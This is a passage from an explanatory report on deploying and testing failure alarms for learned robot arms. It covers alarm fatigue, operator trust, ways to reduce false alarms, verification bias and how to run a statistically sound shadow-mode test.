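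The experiments measured people's opinions of the AI, but an aid can make people's work worse without lowering their opinion of it. Müller cites a 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust. Combined errors also affected opinions and performance differently. In Müller's third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating by only 6 points, although a false alarm alone had lowered it by 16 in the second experiment. But in an earlier study by Müller and colleagues, in which people searched images for faults with an AI's help, a miss together with a false highlight elsewhere in the image hurt performance more than the two errors did separately.

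The studies are consistent if the harm depends on which errors people notice and what those errors could lead to. At the ten-arm site, the operator notices every needless stop, but a packing mistake may not be discovered until a customer receives the order days later. This resembles the difficult tasks, in which false alarms did more damage. When a failure is obvious and dangerous, such as an arm swinging towards a colleague, one miss could destroy confidence in the detector. The site also has about 12 false alarms for every missed failure, so false alarms could do most of the damage even if each did less harm than a miss.

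### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best evidence of what happens over months of real work. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts reviewed 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 89% of them false, the same share as at the ten-arm site.

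In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond to an alarm if the patient had set off many needless ones in the previous two hours. In a larger study there two years later, only 0.5% of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the median response time was about ten minutes. Nurses responded much faster to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms.

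This slowing is called alarm fatigue, but observational studies can't fully separate its possible causes. A nurse may respond slowly because earlier alarms were false or because there is too much else to do. Extra staff at a robot site would help if operators were overloaded, but not if they had stopped trusting the alarms, because each operator would still find that 89% of alarms were false.

### Bypassed safeguards

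People can also disable a safeguard that interrupts their work, and then it no longer protects them. In a 2006 survey by HVBG, the association of German accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. These devices included guard doors that stop the machine when someone opens them. Workers had several motives, including faster work and easier troubleshooting, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of needless stops.

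A failure detector is easier to defeat than a guard door, because anyone with access to the settings can raise the threshold. Control rooms compromise by letting operators shelve a troublesome alarm, which silences it for a limited time before it returns automatically. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends tracking the number of shelved alarms. A robot site could do the same and treat frequent shelving as a sign that the threshold is wrong.

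### Studies of people supervising robots

There is very little direct evidence on people who answer alarms from learned robots in regular service. The closest studies used simulations and did not test a failure detector on a robot arm.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) analysed data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. Participants could see only one of the two tasks at once, and an automatic alert was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. After each of 100 trials, they reported how much they trusted the drones.

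Guo and Yang model trust as a running score. Each success adds an amount w_s to a positive total, each failure adds w_f to a negative total, and trust is the positive total's share of the sum. For a system that succeeds with probability r, trust settles at

r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f].

Failures usually affect trust more than successes do. If a success has a weight of 20 and a failure 50, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%. The model predicted most participants' reported trust well, but some participants' trust swung widely and others' stayed low whatever the drones did.

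Applied to the ten arms, the model predicts very different levels of trust depending on which episodes the operator sees. The detector is right in 89% of all episodes, so an operator who watched every episode would end up with a trust of about 77%. An operator called only when an alarm sounds would see the detector be right 11% of the time, and their trust would settle at about 5%. The model's weights are only illustrative, and the experiment did not test accuracies close to 11%. A display that also counts the episodes in which the detector correctly raised no alarm might narrow the gap in trust.

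Human supervisors also raise false alarms. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) studied people who watch several robots and step in when one seems about to hit an obstacle. A supervisor who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn will step in when there is no danger. The researchers used each supervisor's interventions to estimate the safety margin that person expected, then made the robots keep to it. In a user study, this reduced needless interventions compared with a standard safety controller (p = 0.03), though the robots probably take longer detours around obstacles as a result.

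### Reducing the load on operators

Several changes other than raising the threshold can reduce the number of calls or make each one easier to judge, but few have been tested with people who supervise robots.

**Graded alarms.** A site can give the highest scores an urgent alarm and lower ones a milder signal. If the ten arms used the strict setting for urgent alarms and the original setting for the rest, they would raise 16 urgent alarms an hour, 26% of them true, and 50 mild ones, 6% of them true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988 with people who also had a tracking task, and found that the alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. The nurses' fast response to life-threatening alarms also suggests that grading can help. Grading fails if too many alarms are urgent. The process-industry guideline is for about 5%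 of alarms to be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, whereas 24% of the ten arms' alarms would be urgent.

When the detector raises an alarm, the robot could pause while a slower model checks the video before calling an operator. If that model confirmed 90% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, the operator would receive about 18 calls an hour instead of 66, and 36% would be true. The benefit is smaller if both models make the same mistakes, for example when an unfamiliar box confuses both. Tests on recorded and live robot episodes, such as those in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, have covered alarms that combine two scores, but they measured detection and not how operators responded. The robot must also be able to hold its position safely during the check. Agia's video monitor needed 14 seconds on average, so 66 checks would take about 15 minutes of working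 time an hour from the ten arms combined, far less than 66 operator visits would take.

**Automatic retry.** The robot could back off and try again, and call a person only if the second attempt also raises an alarm. Suppose that a retry after a false alarm is like any new episode, and that a retry after a true alarm succeeds half the time. The operator would then receive about 9 calls an hour. This is optimistic, because whatever caused the first false alarm is often still in front of the camera. The detector would also miss about 2 failures an hour during retries. Feldman and colleagues showed in simulation that automatic detours can prevent drone failures, but their results don't show how much work an automatic response saves a person. Retrying makes no sense after an action that can't be undone, such as pouring the liquid or dropping the glass.

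Operators can judge an alarm faster when it shows the reason, such as "missed grasp" next to a picture of the gripper, than when it is only a red light. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector can name the likely kind of failure, but they tested its accuracy, not whether the label helps operators. A wrong label could draw attention away from the real problem, as the false highlights did in the fault-search study.

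The closest test with people is *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), which explained a learned policy in advance by showing participants how it acts in the few situations where its choice matters most. In the first study, 72 people judged policies that played the video game Pong and said when they would take over. Those who had seen the policy act correctly in critical situations tended to take over less often than those who had only been told that it won 95% of its games. But almost half of those who had seen it act correctly would still have taken over in similar situations. Examples of good behaviour apparently reduce needless interventions, but many remain.

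**Learning from dismissals.** According to Gupta and colleagues, roboticists usually reduce false alarms by adjusting how often or how long an alarm must recur before it stays on the operator's screen, which can hide a true alarm that occurs only once. They propose a model that learns from the alerts an operator dismisses and suppresses similar ones. By 2018, researchers had tried this in computer security but not seriously in robotics. A tired operator may also dismiss true alarms, and the model would then learn to hide those. Training it on the outcomes of episodes instead of on dismissals would avoid this.

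**Fixing the worst sources.** VanCamp reports that in many control systems, ten alarm sources out of thousands produce about 80% of all alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with these "bad actors" because a small effort brings a large improvement. It also suggests testing each proposed change on the past month's alarms. A robot failure detector's alarms may be just as concentrated, for example on one arm with a worn gripper or one product in shiny packaging. If a single product caused half of the ten arms' false alarms, sending it to a human packer would remove about 29 alarms an hour without changing the threshold for everything else.

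**Assigning fewer robots to each person** has the most predictable effect, because halving the number of arms halves each operator's alarms and shortens the wait by much more than half. Precision stays at 11%, however, so operators have just as much reason to doubt each alarm. A site that can afford it should start with fewer robots per person, when the detector is least proven, and add more as calls per robot fall.

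## Testing the alarm in service before relying on it

Giving each operator fewer robot arms makes a new alarm easier to handle, but it doesn't show how often the alarm is right. That is hard to measure once the alarm can stop the robot, because nobody sees how a stopped episode would have ended.

### What a log of stops leaves out

An active alarm at the ten-arm site stops 110 of every 1,000 episodes. The other 890 run to the end, and 8 of them fail. The log has no outcomes for the 110 stopped episodes, so the site's estimates depend on what it assumes would have happened in them.

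| Treatment of the stopped episodes | Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| Left out | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| All counted as caught failures | 11.8% | 93% | 0% |
| All counted as false alarms | 0.8% | 0% | 11% |

A vendor who counts every stop as a failure averted could report a 93% detection rate from this log without inventing a single number.

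Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Patients often have a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only after a positive screening result. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes the screening test appear to catch more disease and raise more false alarms than it does. At the robot site, the outcomes are missing for the positive results instead. The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

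Machine learning researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

Selective labels also distort the next calibration. Suppose the site sets a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate and later recalibrates on the successes in its log. The log is missing every run that would have succeeded but scored above the threshold, because the alarm stopped it. A new 10% threshold therefore also stops a tenth of the remaining 90%, which raises the true false-alarm rate to 19%. A third calibration raises it to 27%.

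Calibrating on every episode causes the opposite error, missed failures. The detector in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps updating its threshold after deployment. In one simulated test, it flagged 94% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.2% when it updated only after successful episodes. When it updated after every episode, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failures, presumably because the failures' high scores raised the threshold.

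### Replaying recorded episodes

Most robot studies avoid hidden outcomes by recording episodes without an alarm and running the detector on the recordings afterwards. Replaying recordings takes little effort, puts nobody at risk and lets a developer try any number of thresholds on the same episodes. A site can do the same if it still has recordings of the current policy from before it switched the alarm on.

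Results from someone else's recordings may not carry over. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test a detector modelled on SAFE. They set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks held out of training.

Replay can also make a detector that mostly tracks elapsed time look better than it is. All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* data ran to the time limit. One simple detector that measured the time since the arm last made progress had an AUROC of 0.98 over whole episodes but only 0.64 over their early part.

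### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the detector runs in service and logs its alarms, but the alarms don't stop the robot. Staff can then see how every episode ends and fill in all four cells of the table of outcomes.

The method is also common in driverless-car testing, where a person drives while the software receives the sensor data but can't steer or brake. This seriously limits the test because, as *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) points out, the log can't show how other road users would have reacted to the software's driving. Tests of a failure alarm largely avoid this problem, because the robot's policy stays in control and the episode ends as it would have without an alarm.

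Shadow mode is good at finding recurring false alarms, as an early example from software shows. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that compiles content from various sources. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor mistook repeated star ratings for a sign of fabricated text. That false alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it the same day. The monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. Such a run is still compatible with a false alarm on one day in nine, and it is not evidence of a good detection rate, which can only be measured when failures occur.

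The drawback of shadow mode is that failures run their course. If a missed failure is as bad as 40 stops, going without an active alarm is as bad for the ten-arm site as 370 extra stops per 1,000 episodes. Where a failure could injure someone, the site needs to keep its other safeguards in place throughout, and it should log the outcome as unknown whenever a person stops the robot.

Shadow mode also can't show how operators respond to the alarm or whether the robot stops safely. Those need a short live trial afterwards.

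### Letting a random share of alarms pass

After the alarm goes live, the site can keep measuring it by letting the robot continue after a random 10% of alarms. Of the 110 alarms per 1,000 episodes, this applies to about 11. Of those episodes, 1.2 end in failure and 9.8 in success.

Each passed alarm stands for ten, so the site has to multiply the counts of true alarms (1.2) and false alarms (9.8) by ten before pooling these outcomes with those of the silent episodes. This restores the true detection rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%. Without the multiplication, the detection rate would be 1.2/9.2, or 13%, and the false-alarm rate 9.8/892, or 1.1%.

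The correction is noisy when the sample contains few failures, because each failure among the alarms let pass adds ten to the estimated number of failures caught. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a similar weakness in medicine, where corrections fail if the test has few false negatives. The ten arms would need about 30 hours to let 200 alarms pass. If 22 of those alarms ended in failure, the 95% interval for precision would be 7% to 16%.

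Software should choose at random which alarms to let pass. An operator would tend to pick the harmless-looking ones, which would make precision look too low. The site should also decide beforehand which tasks are eligible, for example moving cardboard boxes but not glassware. The test would then not measure how well the alarm works on glassware.

### Simulating the rest of the episode

Driverless-car companies face hidden outcomes whenever a safety driver takes over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company Waymo simulates the seconds that would have followed:

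1. The simulator gives the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data at the takeover, and computes the path the car would have taken.
2. It checks whether that path overlaps the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If so, a model of human reactions replaces the other person's recorded path, because a driver behind a braking car, for example, would probably have braked too.

Waymo's data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the rest accounted for 29 of the 47 contacts reported. Counting only actual contacts would have missed those 29.

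Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their models give each person a single reaction, although reaction times vary. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, instead simulates a range of reactions and reports probabilities. One conflict between a car and a cyclist might count as a 20% chance of injury, a 30% chance of property damage and a 50% chance of no collision. The predicted total came within 1% of the real one over more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near-collisions, which is stronger evidence for the total than for any single prediction.

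*RESCUE* saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm every few steps, then restored it and tried different responses, for a total of 128,340 runs. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failures contained a saved moment from which carrying on had at least a 50% chance of success, by a cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted recovery, in which it freezes, lets go if necessary and backs away before trying again.

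They also calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot was worthwhile. The detector that measured time since progress had a false-alarm rate of 7.25% with this policy, but stopping would have been worthwhile only at a rate below 1.01%. This result depends heavily on two assumptions: a reset counted as much as ten typical successful episodes, and a failure counted only as wasted time and another attempt. At a site where a missed failure is as bad as 40 stops, the same alarm would easily be worth using.

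A real arm has no saved state to restore, and a simulator may be wrong about whether a slipping bag would have fallen. Even within simulation, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that restored episodes with camera noise did not match the originals, and had to rerun them. A site can test its simulator on shadow-mode episodes by cutting each one at the alarm, simulating the rest and comparing the result with what happened. Waymo does a similar check with closed-course driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects relying on only simulation or only driving.

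### Judging video and labelling outcomes

People can also watch the video of a stopped episode and judge whether it would have failed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) used a similar approach in medicine, with experts estimating how patients would have recovered when treatment decisions had hidden the outcome. The researchers evaluated these cases separately from those with known outcomes, and a robot site should do the same.

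Reviewers who know that an alarm sounded may be more likely to see a failure in the clip. The site should therefore hide whether an alarm sounded and mix in clips from shadow-mode episodes, cut off at similar moments. The site knows how those episodes ended, so it can use them to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

Completed episodes also need careful labels. People who neither built the detector nor answered its alarms should assign them, using a definition of failure written before the test. Two people should label each doubtful episode independently, and the site should add later evidence such as barcode scans and customer returns. An AI model can do a cheap first pass, for which Podolinsky and colleagues paid about one cent per failed episode.

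When failures are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can distort the measured detection rate. Suppose labellers recognise all 20 failures in 1,000 episodes but also mark 1% of the 980 successes as failures. The log then contains about 30 failures, a third of them false. If the detector raised an alarm in 12 of the real failures and a false alarm in one of the mislabelled successes, its detection rate appears to be 44% instead of 60%. The false-alarm rate stays at about 10%.

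Overlooked failures can make the detector look better than it is. If labellers miss two subtle failures that the detector also missed, the detection rate appears to be 12/18, or 67%, instead of 12/20, or 60%. Finding overlooked failures requires rechecking a random sample of the labelled successes. Rechecking every labelled failure catches successes mislabelled as failures, and takes little time because there are only about 30 to watch.

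### How many failures the test needs

Catching 45 failures in a row gives 90% confidence that an alarm misses at most 5% of failures. A buyer who wants 95% confidence needs the alarm to catch 59 in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If 2% of episodes fail, collecting that many failures takes about 2,950 episodes, or 49 robot-hours. The ten arms together would take about five hours.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed | Episodes at a 2% base rate | Robot-hours | Episodes at a 0.5% base rate |
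|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 49 | 11,800 |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 78 | 18,600 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 103 | 24,800 |

These are averages. To be 95% sure of seeing 59 failures at a 2% base rate, the site should plan for about 3,600 episodes.

One miss among the 59 means that the true miss rate could be as high as 7.8%. The tester has to fix the number of allowed misses in advance, because extending the test to 93 failures after that miss, and allowing one miss in total, raises the probability of passing an alarm with a 5% miss rate from 4.9% to 7.5%. A test that allows no misses can also reject good alarms, since an alarm that misses only 2% of failures would pass just 30% of the time.

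Published tests on real robots are often far smaller. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task and raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful runs. These counts are compatible with a detection rate from 39% to 94% and a false-alarm rate up to 53%.

A tester can save time by inducing failures, and may produce 59 in an afternoon by covering a camera, moving an object or loading the wrong product. But induced failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, because the disturbance is sudden and visible, and the detector may react to the disturbance instead of the coming failure. The test should therefore include disturbed episodes in which the robot succeeds, since a detector that reacts to the disturbance would raise false alarms in them.

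The mix of induced failures should also match the mix of failures in the site's own log. In Podolinsky and colleagues' data, missed or insecure grasps made up 57% of failures on the real arm but only 9% on the largest simulated benchmark. Induced failures are best used as a first screen. An alarm that misses several of them can go back to the developer at once, but one that catches them all still has to be tested on natural failures.

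### Why repeated episodes count for less

The figure of 59 assumes independent failures, but failures cluster. The detector will probably catch nearly all or nearly none of the failures that one loose camera causes, so together they provide little more evidence than a single failure.

If failures come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, a standard formula estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of failures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Sixty failures in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, provide about as much information as 60/2.8, or 21, independent failures.

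One set of episodes in *RESCUE* contained 481 variants of only ten basic tasks. Resampling whole tasks instead of episodes made the 95% interval for the extra cost of one alarm 2.3 times as wide. The five-hour test of the ten arms is therefore too short in practice, even if it yields 59 failures. Spreading the same number of episodes over several weeks, all ten arms and the full range of products gives much stronger evidence.

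### A test report to ask for

The entries below describe a hypothetical shadow-mode test of the ten-arm detector, with 3,000 episodes sampled over four weeks. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated as if episodes were independent. A real report should also give intervals calculated by resampling days or tasks.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Base rate | 60 failures in 3,000 episodes: 2.0% (1.6–2.6%) |
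| Detection rate | 36 of 60 failures: 60% (47–71%) |
| False-alarm rate, per episode | 294 of 2,940 successes: 10% (9–11%) |
| Precision | 36 of 330 alarms: 11% (8–15%) |
| Alarms per hour | 6.6 per arm, 66 for the site |
| Lead time | Alarm by the time the failure began in 21 of 60 failures: 35% (24–48%) |
| Cartons | 16 of 20 failures caught; 100 false alarms in 1,980 successes (5%) |
| Bags | 20 of 40 failures caught; 194 false alarms in 960 successes (20%) |

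The results by task may change the decision. Bags account for a third of the episodes but two-thirds of the false alarms, and the detector misses half of the failures with bags. A buyer might accept this alarm for cartons and keep a person watching the bags.

The report should also state the threshold, when the developer fixed it, and the versions of the policy and detector. It should name the people who labelled the outcomes, give the labellers' measured error rate, and list every excluded episode with the reason. It should show natural and induced failures in separate rows.

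Finally, the report should list the events that make it invalid. The alarm should be recalibrated and go through a new period in shadow mode after a new policy version, a replaced camera or gripper, a new type of product, or a warning from the site's running check on false alarms or scores. Before the alarm goes live, the supplier and the buyer should agree on the limits for that check and on who may return the alarm to shadow mode.
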